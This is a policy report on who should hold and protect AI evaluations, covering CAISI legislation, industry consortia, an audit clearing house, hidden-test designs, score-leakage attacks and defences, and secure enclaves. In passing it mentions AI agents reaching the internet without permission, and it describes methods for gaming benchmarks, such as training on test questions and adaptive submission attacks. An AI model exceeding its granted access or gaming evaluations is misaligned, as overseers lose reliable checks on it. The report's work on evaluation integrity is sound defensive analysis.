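The administration has intervened in CAISI's staffing too. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, was pushed out in April after four days as director. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. It also reports that CAISI played only a marginal part in later decisions to restrict Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, even though CAISI staff were testing them. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that weakened agencies and openness to outside interests have damaged trust in the government's ability to oversee AI.

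The usual reply is that Congress should put the institute into law. Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, would do so. He introduced it on June 18, and the House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 a week later. The American Institute of Physics's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists no later action on the bill.

The version before the committee would protect CAISI's existence better than its independence. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would let the Commerce Secretary appoint the director, with no fixed term and no limit on the grounds for dismissal. The director "may" publish evaluations but would not have to. The removal of Burns and the pause in publication could therefore happen again under the new law.

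The bill also wouldn't guarantee any money. It would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would have to appropriate the money each year. The centre's legal basis would expire five years after the bill became law. Obernolte proposed raising the amount to $100 million and then withdrew the amendment, saying it wasn't yet possible to know exactly what CAISI would need. Transformer's sources gave another reason, a House rule that stops a bill from authorising more than the Appropriations Committee's ceiling, which was $20 million.

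The centre could partly avoid slow hiring by appointing up to 15 experts outside the normal civil service rules and paying them up to the vice president's salary. Fifteen experts might be enough to lead several research teams, but UK AISI already has more than 100 technical staff. Obernolte withdrew a second amendment that would have let the centre hire as many experts as it needed.

Under the bill, the centre could not regulate developers, and it would need their consent to publish information they had provided. No government in the United States could use that information to regulate the activity it concerned. These protections should make companies more willing to hand over unreleased models. But they also give a company some control over what the public learns, since a developer that disliked a result could argue that the report revealed its confidential information.

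A more independent institute would have a director with a fixed term, whom the government could dismiss only for misconduct or failure to do the job. It would receive several years' funding in advance and have to publish every result by a set date, with dangerous details removed. The duty to publish may matter most, because outsiders would notice a missing report. Without that duty, they can't tell whether the institute found nothing, is still working or has orders to keep quiet.

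Independence can also reduce an institute's influence. UK AISI, which sits inside a government department, has no regulatory powers either. But its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director used to work for GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency. Transformer credits the institute with more influence across government than CAISI has. An institute that ministers trust may get better access to secrets and have its warnings heard. That closeness to government would be a disadvantage for a custodian whose test is meant to rank companies fairly, including foreign ones.

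### Other governments

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission, through its AI Office, can evaluate a general-purpose AI model, demand access to it and fine a developer that refuses. CAISI and UK AISI, by contrast, depend on developers' agreement, so a company that expects a bad result could in principle stop cooperating.

Compulsory access makes that escape harder, but a developer that could face legal duties because of a score has more reason to train its model for the test, dispute the method or look for the hidden questions. A regulator that holds its own tests also acts as both examiner and judge, the arrangement Liu criticises at the NSA. The EU could reduce this problem by having outside experts conduct some evaluations, as the AI Act allows.

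National institutes also have trouble winning trust abroad. CAISI's mandate includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards. A Chinese developer would have little reason to send an unreleased model to such a body, and a buyer in India or Brazil might wonder whether its comparisons are fair. American buyers would probably have the same doubts about a Chinese government leaderboard. Obernolte's bill would let the centre share information with similar institutes in other countries, except those the United States counts as adversaries.

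An international network of institutes could help with this. The US Commerce and State Departments hosted its first meeting in San Francisco, and it is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. It has published a list of key practices and open questions on measuring AI. Shared methods make results easier to compare, but they don't give the network a budget for tools or a hidden test of its own. The joint work on Kimi K3 goes further, because two governments with somewhat different interests endorsed the same findings. But the United States and Britain are close allies, so their agreement is unlikely to persuade a sceptic in China.

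Five countries could instead share custody of a test. Each would write a fifth of the questions and keep them secret, and a developer would submit its model to all five. A leak in one country would then spoil only a fifth of the test, and a score far out of line on one country's questions would suggest bias. However, either the developer would have to trust five governments with its model, or the governments would have to trust the developer's servers with their questions.

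### Paying for tools without running them

Governments can support shared tools without taking charge of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI series of reasoning tests, recommended a mix of government support and control when the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. Its *Benchmarks Matter* proposed a national benchmarking hub at NIST or another agency. The hub would coordinate testing across the government, maintain a portfolio of important benchmarks and report regularly to policymakers. Existing research groups and nonprofits would supply the benchmarks, and the government would fund them as it already funds other research.

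The foundation would be an obvious candidate for this money, so it isn't a neutral adviser. But its plan avoids several of the problems above. Outside groups can hire at market pay, keep publishing when an agency stops, and work with foreign colleagues who would never log in to a US government server. If the government requires them to release their software under an open licence, others can continue the work when the funding ends. A hidden test can't be released openly, so it would need a second custodian.

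A draft law called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act takes the separation further. According to Cybersecurity Dive, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish assessments of their models' risks, and CAISI would certify independent organisations to audit them. The government would then check the auditors and need fewer testers of its own. The auditors would still need sound harnesses and uncontaminated tests, and requiring audits does not by itself fund either.

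CAISI's present budget would leave little for contracts and grants. If the limited centre in IFP's plan spent the same share on them as the equipped one, it would have about $2 million a year, roughly a third of what Alpha-Omega gave away in 2025. IFP suggests that Congress could also create a foundation for companies and philanthropies to support NIST's work. The foundation would raise money and make fellowships and partnerships easier to set up, but it would reintroduce private donors, possibly including the companies whose models CAISI tests.

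Governments have a strong claim to run tests that involve classified knowledge and to hold the test questions, because few others can do so safely. For harnesses, public benchmarks and ordinary test servers, their main advantage is money, which they can give to people who already know the tools. A five-year contract would protect a university's test server from the yearly budget cycle better than an annual grant, although a determined administration could probably cancel it. Britain's Inspect shows that a government can also build a good tool itself, and because the code is open, users don't have to trust every later British government to maintain it.

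## The case for an industry consortium or independent clearing house

An AI company can apply a testing rule in all its offices the day it agrees to the rule, whereas a law can take years to pass and usually applies only within one jurisdiction. The companies that build the most capable models also have the money and computing power to test them. OpenAI may have used more computing power to investigate the July break-in than CAISI's annual budget would buy.

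The companies that develop leading AI models employ most of the people who understand the safety of those models, according to an essay in Fortune (2026). It adds that outside groups such as METR and Apollo Research also have much of the expertise, but that the field lacks a system that requires and rewards independent testing. An industry body could create one by requiring its members to undergo independent tests and paying for the tests out of their fees.

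Recent events give some support to the claim about speed. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, September 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a joint commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls. By early December the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Obernolte's bill on CAISI, introduced in June, had still not got beyond committee. But the commitment is voluntary and all six companies are American, so it is poor evidence that industry rules can apply in both the United States and China. The companies would also hire their own auditors, the arrangement a clearing house would replace.

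### Fees, votes and ownership of the questions

A consortium is a group of organisations that pool money, staff or knowledge to do something none of them could easily do alone. It is usually a nonprofit with written rules on who may join, what they pay and who votes. A board sets the budget and hires staff. Working groups, made up mostly of engineers on loan from the members, do technical work such as choosing tasks for a benchmark or maintaining its harness.

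Fees reduce free riding only if non-members miss out on something. A consortium could let everyone read its leaderboard for free but allow only paying laboratories to enter their models.

The rules must also specify who owns the test questions. If each member keeps the rights to the questions it wrote, a member that leaves can withdraw them and spoil the test. Members can avoid this by transferring ownership to the consortium, but a company that gives up its rights still knows the answers. Suppose five laboratories each write 100 questions for a 500-question test. The consortium could score each laboratory only on the 400 questions that the others wrote. But each laboratory would then answer a different set of questions, and each would have a reason to write questions that its rivals' models get wrong. Hiring outside experts to write the questions costs more but avoids both problems.

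### What rivals may agree on

Competition law limits what a consortium's members can do together. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat price-fixing between competitors as illegal whatever the reason, but they generally judge technical standards by weighing their benefits against their harm to competition.

Consortium members could probably agree on a scoring method, warn each other about an attack, or set minimum security standards for anyone who holds a copy of a test. They would take a much bigger antitrust risk if they discussed prices or release dates, or agreed to boycott an evaluator that gave them low scores. A joint promise to pause training after an alarming result is harder to judge, because it would restrict what members can sell even if they made it purely for safety.

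An independent staff can reduce the risk by collecting confidential information from each laboratory and passing on only what the others need. A plan in Tech Policy Press for funding outside assessments would also have an independent nonprofit run a pooled fund, partly to ease antitrust concerns.

The European Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors are most favourable to standards that anyone can help write, that are developed through an open procedure, and that nobody has to follow. A safety consortium can easily meet the first two conditions, but the third conflicts with its purpose, which is largely to make its members follow its standards.

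### Five existing bodies

Several groups already bring AI companies or researchers together to work on testing or security.

| Body | Who pays | Who decides | What it maintains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLCommons | Mainly member companies, through dues | A board, with working groups that aim for consensus | Benchmarks of computing speed and model safety |
| Frontier Model Forum | The AI developers that belong to it | Its member companies | Guidance on safety and a channel for sharing threats |
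| AI Alliance | Members, largely by contributing staff and code | Members' work groups, on technical matters | Open tools, including some for evaluation |
| EvalEval Coalition | Researchers and their institutions, largely in staff time | Researchers who organise the projects | The EveryEvalEver database and research on evaluation |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | Probably member companies, as in most Linux Foundation projects | Probably a members' board and a technical committee | Open security tools |

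MLCommons is the only one of the five that clearly secures evaluation infrastructure. It grew out of MLPerf, a set of tests of how fast different computers train and run AI models. In 2024 it released AILuminate, which tests how chatbots respond to requests involving hazards such as violent crime and suicide. MLCommons secures AILuminate by keeping a large set of its prompts hidden for official tests.

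MLPerf also shows how rivals can check each other. Companies run the speed tests on their own machines, and the other entrants can examine the results and object before publication. A chip maker has a strong commercial reason to find a mistake in a competitor's entry. Such checking works less well for hidden tests, because the reviewers would need to see the questions.

The Frontier Model Forum has more of the leading AI developers but doesn't run a shared test server. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In 2025 the members agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Only companies that develop frontier models can join, which leaves out hosts. If OpenAI had used this channel in late May, when its staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission, the warning could have gone to every member without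 reaching Hugging Face.

IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance in 2023 to promote open AI development. Its *Trust and Safety Evaluations* (2024) describes a project to classify the things worth testing, write programs to test them, build leaderboards that users can adapt, and assemble a standard set of open-source tools. This work could make evaluation cheaper, but it doesn't include guarding other people's tests. The EvalEval Coalition keeps its database on Hugging Face and so depends on that company's security.

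Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on July 27, 2026, six days after OpenAI admitted the break-in. The founders included Cisco, Cloudflare, IBM and Hugging Face, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026). They wanted to give defenders advanced open tools that defenders could trust and control. Hugging Face had needed such tools when commercial models refused to help it. The alliance joined the Linux Foundation (2026) in September to build a shared set of defences. A small test host could benefit a great deal from these tools but would still need someone to install them and respond to the alarms.

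### The 2023 proposal for an international consortium

*An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposes an organisation that includes both developers and outside evaluators. The consortium would coordinate tests for large-scale dangers, set standards quickly and advise regulators. Members with no conflict of interest would make the decisions, while those with a real or apparent conflict could take part without the same powers.

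Suppose a laboratory plans to train a model with more computing power than any before it. The laboratory applies to the consortium before training begins, and the consortium classifies the planned model as "frontier" or "fringe", mainly by the amount of computing power. A fringe model is no larger than models that evaluators already understand, but it still needs strict tests. This model is clearly frontier, so the consortium divides the testing among several accredited evaluators according to their strengths. One might test the model's hacking ability, and another might test whether it deceives users.

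The consortium also sets the price of each test, so evaluators can't win work by charging less. The consortium can offer more for tests of risks that too few people study, and it could limit the number of accredited evaluators for each risk. Gruetzemacher and colleagues expect competition for these places to keep standards high, although a cap would also protect established evaluators from newcomers.

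The evaluators test the model repeatedly during training. They also try to provoke dangerous behaviour that existing tests don't cover, a practice called red teaming. If they discover a dangerous new ability, the consortium warns other developers and evaluators, updates its standards and coordinates a response, which could include a pause. Each evaluator then writes a report that recommends approving or rejecting the model.

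The consortium could hide evaluators' names from the developer so that they wouldn't lose future work for rejecting a model. Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit that this may be unrealistic because evaluators and developers know each other well. They want the consortium to be as open as safety and national security allow, with outside audits to check that it is. The public might therefore see the decision and a summary of the reasons, but not instructions for reproducing a dangerous result. A rejection would stop a model's release only if a regulator or an agreement among the members made it binding.

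The proposal leaves open who would pay. The money could come from governments, from dues that evaluators pay out of their fees from developers, or from both. The fixed prices would also conflict with the ban on price-fixing. The paper suggests that regulators could set the prices themselves or that the law could make an exception, but either would reduce the speed that makes an industry body attractive.

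### The proposed clearing house

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists memo by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes that AI companies pay for tests without choosing the auditors. The memo points out that car buyers don't rely on manufacturers' own crash tests, while AI companies still test their own models or pick the firms that do. Its clearing house would be a federal body funded by fees from companies that opt in. It would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, assign auditors to audits and help new firms enter the market.

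A laboratory that wanted an audit would pay its fee to the clearing house. The clearing house would choose an accredited firm with no conflict of interest and pay it from the common fund. The auditor would get access to the model, run the tests and write a report. The laboratory should not be able to replace the auditor or withhold payment after seeing the findings. The clearing house could give the laboratory a few weeks to correct factual errors and then publish the result with dangerous details removed.

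Unusually good evidence for this kind of arrangement comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that measured their emissions, and many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories. At some factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others repeat a sample of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

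The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't establish how much of the improvement came from assigning the auditors. Checking a reading from a chimney is also easier than checking a judgement about whether a model would deceive its users. A clearing house should therefore also copy the experiment's repeat measurements by having a second firm rerun a sample of the tests.

The clearing house's federal status is a weakness. The memo warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have reduced the independence of federal agencies and exposed them to more partisan influence, so it would leave the testing to private firms under government oversight. But an administration that wanted a particular result could still pressure the officials who accredit and assign those firms. Choosing among qualified auditors by lottery, as in Gujarat, would make that harder.

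Neither proposal is mainly meant to protect tools like GAIA's answer key, but the clearing house would be easier to adapt for that purpose because it could hold hidden questions, release them only to the assigned auditor, and record who had seen them. This would reduce the number of copies but give intruders one very valuable target.

### Members who weaken the rules

Companies have captured standards bodies before. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association, whose electrical code many US states and cities adopt as law, was due to vote on whether to approve plastic tubing for wiring. Makers of steel tubing paid for 230 people to join the association and attend the meeting, and the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. A plastic manufacturer sued one of the steel companies and won damages, but only years after the vote. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the association's role in writing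 the code didn't protect the steel company from antitrust law.

AI developers could weaken a test more quietly, by raising the threshold for a dangerous result or favouring lenient evaluators. Gruetzemacher and colleagues warn that when developers can choose their evaluators, the least demanding ones win the most business. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, similarly warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people. At least one developer, Anthropic, accepts part of this criticism. It has called for pooled funding and safeguards against shopping around for evaluators, according to fathomai's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, though that publication itself favours independent verification.

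The usual remedy is to give board seats to people with no stake in the results. On a board of seven, three independent members can object to a weaker rule, but it takes four to block it. They also need their own technical staff, or they will depend on engineers lent by the member companies.

CERN, the European physics laboratory, offers some evidence that a body can keep funding separate from voting power. Its member states pay according to the size of their economies, but each has one vote. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that big contributors have sometimes sought more influence and largely failed. However, CERN doesn't evaluate its funders, so they have less to gain from influencing its decisions.

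Financial auditing is a closer parallel. Commenters told NTIA (2024), a US agency that advises on technology policy, that companies could capture the AI auditors they hire. Some suggested copying the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the collapse of the energy company Enron. At most two of the board's five members may be accountants. Phillip Lamoreaux, an accounting researcher, found in 2016 that foreign auditors whom the board could inspect reported more weaknesses in their clients' controls than those it couldn't. This is encouraging evidence for outside inspection, but it doesn't isolate the effect of limiting the number of accountants on the board.

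LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes relying on insurers instead, by requiring developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money, which gives it a reason to test carefully. But it would have little reason to care about a misleading leaderboard score that never leads to a claim.

### Outsiders and small laboratories

The US government set up the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative in 2021 to help companies and agencies respond to cyberattacks together. Its first members came largely from the biggest cloud and security companies, and it never published clear criteria for joining. Government advisers later told it to explain its membership rules, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). An AI consortium that chose its members the same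 way could write tests suited to their products and leave everyone else without a verified score.

Reduced fees for small members would remove the simplest barrier. If a consortium of 20 laboratories needed $5 million a year, the six largest could pay $750,000 each and the other 14 about $36,000 each. But there is little evidence that discounts give small members real influence. A working group that meets for four hours a week takes about a tenth of one employee's time, which matters far more to a university team of five than to Google. Discounts also don't help groups whose work makes them ineligible, as hosts are for the Frontier Model Forum.

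A consortium could go further by publishing its entry criteria, paying small members for their time and letting non-members buy a test at cost. Being able to buy a test probably matters most to a small laboratory, which may care more about getting a fair score than about attending meetings. A clearing house would have an advantage here, because a laboratory could get an audit without joining a group of its competitors.

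### Members who leave

A voluntary body can collapse quickly. In the earlier example, six of the 20 laboratories could pay about $833,000 each to prevent a leak and still come out ahead. If one left, the other five would have to pay $1 million each, as much as a leak would cost each of them. If a second left, the remaining four would have to pay $1.25 million each, and they would be better off letting the leak happen.

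To keep its members, the consortium has to give them an exclusive benefit worth more than the $833,000 a laboratory would save by leaving, such as the right to a verified score. Requiring two years' notice of departure would also give the other members time to find a replacement. The clearing house has a similar weakness. Its fee is opt-in, so a company that expects a bad audit could stay out.

FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, suggests that companies will stay in an evaluation scheme if enough business depends on it. Cloud companies generally need FedRAMP authorisation to sell to federal agencies, and hundreds of services have gone through the programme. According to the Federation of American Scientists, independent assessors examine each service and an agency makes the final decision. But cloud companies usually choose and pay their own assessors, so FedRAMP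 is much better evidence that a big customer can get companies to take part than that the assessors are independent.

Governments, banks and other large buyers could refuse to use any model that lacks a verified score. Each buyer can set that condition for its own purchases with little legal risk. But if the AI companies in a consortium agreed among themselves to cut off a rival that left, a court might well consider it an illegal boycott.

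## Can test answers stay secret while the test stays open to scrutiny?

Anyone can check a published test, but the companies whose models it ranks can also train on it. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) cites two experiments on GSM8k, a public set of school mathematics problems. In one, researchers corrected the faulty questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B had made the same number of errors on the original version, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on the corrected one. In the other, researchers wrote new problems of the same kind, and some models' accuracy fell by up to 13%. Publishing the test let outsiders find mistakes that had hidden a large difference between two models, but it probably also helped some models memorise answers.

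Developers can't easily train on a hidden test, but outsiders can't tell whether its answer key is right or whether its questions favor one company's models. Test designers have tried to compromise by hiding only part of a test, or all of it for a limited time.

### Four ways to hide a test

ARC-AGI-2, the ARC Prize Foundation's test of reasoning with coloured grids, has three sets of 120 evaluation tasks. Anyone can practise on the public set. The foundation doesn't publish the "semi-private" set, but sends it to AI companies' servers when it tests their models. It keeps the third set fully private and uses it for final competition scores, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

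Comparing scores on the public and semi-private sets can expose overfitting, which is tuning a model to particular questions instead of improving the underlying skill. ARC Prize accepts an outside team's result on ARC-AGI-2 only if the two scores are within 3 percentage points. It also tracks the gap over time, because a narrowing gap can mean that the semi-private tasks have leaked. But the gap also narrows when models approach a perfect score on both sets. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), so a narrowing gap is now the least reliable sign of a leak on that test, which has been exposed the longest.

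Kaggle's competitions give participants all the test questions but none of the answers. Participants upload their answers, and Kaggle marks one portion to produce a live score. After the deadline, it ranks everyone on the other portion. In a contest to predict the quality of photos, 3,600 of the 12,000 test items counted towards the live score and 8,400 towards the final one, so tuning to the live score doesn't help in the final ranking. The weakness for AI benchmarks is that a company could pay experts to answer the visible questions and then train on their answers.

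Some tests instead use a program to generate fresh questions from a rule, much as a teacher changes the numbers in a sum. Memorising old answers then doesn't help, but a developer who has the program can produce unlimited practice material. Such a test can therefore still need a custodian to keep some of its rules secret. *Continual-ARC* (2026), which tests how well AI systems keep learning, has a private set of rules for this reason. One of its tracks uses 50 rules, chosen from 98 candidates after six that matched public puzzles were dropped. The organisers run each developer's code on their own copy of the test and never send the tasks out.

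A custodian can also retire questions on a schedule and then publish them. ARC Prize releases a new version of its benchmark roughly once a year. Outsiders eventually see the old questions, and a leak does damage for a shorter time. But the custodian has to pay to replace the test even when nothing has leaked.

| Design | What everyone can see | What stays secret | Who holds the secret |
|---|---|---|---|
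| Public set with hidden sets behind it | Practice tasks and scores | Tasks used for official scores | The benchmark's creators |
| Kaggle's split scoring | All questions and a live score | Answers, and final scores until the deadline | The competition's organiser and Kaggle |
| Fresh questions | Examples, and often the program | The rules behind the private set | The benchmark's creators |
| Scheduled retirement | Questions from past rounds | Questions in the current round | An examining body, or many separate authors |

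### Private questions with a public design

Truong, Wang and colleagues, a team led from Stanford, argue in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that the choice between public and private tests is too crude. They would keep a benchmark's content private and change it often, but publish its whole design. The content is the questions, the answer key and the scoring rules. The design is the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so.

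One model is the SAT, an American college entrance exam. The College Board, which runs it, keeps current questions confidential but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. NIST's tests of face recognition software work similarly. NIST hides the images, lets any vendor enter and publishes detailed results, including differences in error rates between demographic groups. By contrast, Stanford publishes nearly all the questions and models' answers from its HELM benchmark, which makes the benchmark easier to train on.

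The case for hiding test content rests partly on signs of memorisation. GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from a programming contest site but none of ten recent ones. Economic theory also supports hiding content, since developers have less reason to tune a model to a test whose exact contents they can't predict. But Truong and colleagues also cite work on a "price of opacity", in which hiding a rule makes decisions less accurate because the rule's writers don't know what the people being judged believe about it.

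They are less clear about scoring. Their definition includes the rules for marking and combining answers in the private content, but they later list scoring methods among the things to publish. Publication seems better for most tests, because a custodian could change a secret formula, and so the ranking, without anyone noticing.

A public design also wouldn't have revealed the mistakes in GSM8k. GSM8k had a clear purpose and simple scoring, but some of its questions were wrong. Somebody outside the custodian's team has to read the questions, either in confidence while the test is in use or publicly after it is retired. Truong and colleagues don't choose a custodian, but among the bodies they study, they give the highest marks for trust to NIST, which has no commercial stake in the results, and to Stanford's own HELM.

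### Secrecy that ends with the round

Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, rely on publication after the event. They propose PeerBench, a system in which many "validators" write tests and check one another's work. It depends on hashes. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single comma in the file changes the code, but nobody can use the code to reconstruct the file. A round lasts about a month:

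1. Each validator writes secret questions and a scoring rule, then publishes a hash of them.
2. The validator puts the questions to every registered model, saves the answers and publishes hashes of those too.
3. A public source of random numbers picks some of the questions for immediate release. Other validators compare them with the hashes and run them again.
4. At the end of the round, the validator publishes everything, and nobody uses those questions for official scores again.
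5. Validators rate each other's questions. Better-rated tests count for more in the final scores, and a validator with a very poor reputation loses a deposit.

Only models released before the validators write the questions can take part in a round. A company therefore gains much less from recording the questions, because they will probably be out of use by the time it has trained a new model on them.

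Hashes prove that a validator didn't alter the questions, but the validator could still have shown them to a friend at an AI company beforehand. Wohnig and colleagues concede that the protection against training on the questions depends on honest validators, though they expect suspicious differences between validators' scores to expose some collusion. The rating system could also discourage good criticism. Reviewers gain reputation when their ratings are close to the final consensus, so a reviewer who spots a flaw that everyone else missed would lose reputation. The paper leaves a collusion-resistant scoring system to future work.

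Each validator holds different questions, so one leak would spoil only part of a round. Someone still has to run the central server that checks identities, schedules reviews and publishes the leaderboard. Wohnig and colleagues suggest NIST, MLCommons or a new nonprofit.

Cruz and Aji propose a similar exam, run like the International Mathematical Olympiad and held perhaps once a year. Participants would hand over or freeze their models before learning what kinds of task to expect. Organisers would run every model with the same harness, then publish the tasks and the software. A small committee would choose and seal the tasks, and different people would run the models and write the report, so that no group controlled the whole process. Nobody has held such an event, and with only a handful of tasks, the ranking could depend heavily on which skills the committee chose to test.

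### How scores give information away

Even a server that nobody breaks into gives something away each time it returns a score. Suppose a test has 400 questions, and a model would get exactly half of all such questions right. Its score will still vary, depending on which 400 questions it gets. The standard error, a measure of the typical size of this variation, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.025,

or 2.5 percentage points. A single score is as likely to be too high as too low. But if a company enters 20 equally good models and publishes the best result, it will usually be publishing good luck. The highest of 20 independent results is on average about 1.87 standard errors above the true score, so the published figure will be about 4.7 points too high. With 100 entries the excess is about 6.3 points. The entries may well be variants of one model that fail on the same questions, as when companies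 have tested many private versions, and then the excess is smaller.

A team that learns from each score can score much higher than its luckiest random entry. Blum and Hardt (2015) describe one such attack in *The Ladder*, for tests with two possible answers per question. The team submits random answer sheets, keeps those that score at least 50%, and answers each question by majority vote among them. If it submitted 100 random sheets to the 400-question test, it would keep about 50, with an average score of roughly 52%. Their majority vote would score about 61%. The team would still know nothing about the subject, so it would score about 50% on new questions.

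Rounding the scores is a weak defence. Blum and Hardt prove that the attack still works when every reported score is off by up to 1/√n, where n is the number of questions. For 400 questions, that is 5 percentage points.

This is a worst case, and honest competitors may do little damage. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting in 1,785 submissions to the photo contest. But that contest had thousands of test items, while many AI benchmarks have a few hundred or fewer. By 2024 the ARC Prize organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks and acknowledged the risk of overfitting, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026).

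### Leaderboards that reveal less

Blum and Hardt's solution, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and rounds that score to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the old one. With a margin of 2 points, a team that scored 50, 51.5, 52.6 and 53.5 would see 50, 50, 52 and 52. A score can rise by 2 points at most 50 times between 0 and 100, so even thousands of submissions produce few informative replies. In the attack with random sheets, the team would learn nothing from most of the replies.

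On an ordinary leaderboard, the possible error grows in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions. Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's error, with high probability, is no more than a constant times

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3).

This grows extremely slowly with k. The guarantee covers only the best score so far, and it assumes that the questions are a random sample of the problems the test is meant to represent. It also assumes that each team has one account, unless the organiser applies the rule to places in the ranking rather than teams. If a participant has several accounts, the number of questions needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts, according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015).

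For a small benchmark, the guarantee is almost useless. With 1,000 submissions and 400 questions, the formula gives an error bound of 32 points, ignoring the constant. Getting it below 3 points would take about a million questions. The Ladder performed far better in practice. A simulated attack on 4,000 test items produced only a small bias, and in the photo contest the Ladder changed the order of just a few of the top ten.

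*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) offers another solution, a "reusable holdout", which needs an open set of questions as well as a hidden one. When a developer submits a model, the server compares its scores on the two sets. If they differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, the server returns only the open score, so the developer learns little more than that the two roughly agree. If they differ by more, the server returns the hidden score with some random noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. It also adds noise to the threshold so that developers can't work out its exact value. When the budget reaches zero, the server stops answering.

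Dwork and colleagues prove that the answers will very probably stay accurate even if the number of submissions is exponentially large in the number of hidden questions, as long as the number of submissions that overfit the open set stays below roughly the square of the number of hidden questions. The proof assumes that the hidden questions are independent random draws from the population of problems the score is supposed to describe.

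To test the method, the researchers generated 10,000 hidden examples with random labels, so that no program could truly do better than 50%. A common way of choosing variables, by checking them against the hidden examples, produced an apparent accuracy of over 63%. The reusable holdout prevented this and gave estimates correct to within about 4 percentage points. The experiment used looser settings than the proof requires, so it shows that the method can work in practice but doesn't test the guarantee.

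The method would work poorly for AI benchmarks if models had memorised the open questions. They would score much higher on those than on the hidden ones, and each submission would use up some of the budget. For a test with a few hundred questions, a strict cap on submissions and a final run on unused questions are probably more reliable than either method.

### When the model's maker can record the questions

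Limiting what scores reveal doesn't help if the developer can record the questions. That risk arises mainly with closed models. Their developers don't release the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so evaluators usually have to test these models on the developers' own servers.

The cheapest protection is a contract. ARC Prize requires every company whose model it tests to agree not to keep the data, but acknowledges that some tasks may still leak over time. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a privacy test for agents that operate computer screens, also rules out using its private set without adequate promises about retention. A company with a reputation to lose has reason to keep such promises. But a custodian can't inspect the company's servers, and a contract doesn't stop an engineer from accidentally including old logs in training data.

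A custodian can refuse to test a model if the developer's terms don't protect the test questions well enough. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a requirement to retain users' data for 30 days, according to the LessWrong review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: The System Card*. DeepLearning.AI reported in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on those terms. The refusal protected the questions but left the public without an official score for a leading model. In July, ARC Prize did publish semi-private results for another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.

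Testing on neutral hardware means sending the developer's model to the questions rather than the questions to the developer. ARC Prize does this in its competition, where entries run without internet access. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) reports that ARC-AGI-2 entries get four graphics processors with 24 gigabytes of memory each and at most 12 hours. Within those limits, a model with 27 billion parameters could generate about 62,000 tokens, or word fragments, for each puzzle. That is enough for one long attempt but not two, so the result depends partly on the hardware. Leading models are much larger, and their developers are reluctant to hand over the weights.

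Cryptographic methods try to keep both the developer's model and the evaluator's questions private. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues for them on the grounds that people can't fully trust an outside evaluation if the evaluator has no privacy from the company under test. The most developed method uses a secure enclave, a computer whose chip encrypts everything in its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The chip signs a report of exactly which software it is running. The developer and the evaluator each check that report against the code they have approved. The developer then sends in the model and the evaluator sends in the questions, both encrypted. The enclave runs the test, releases only the results they agreed to release and shuts down.

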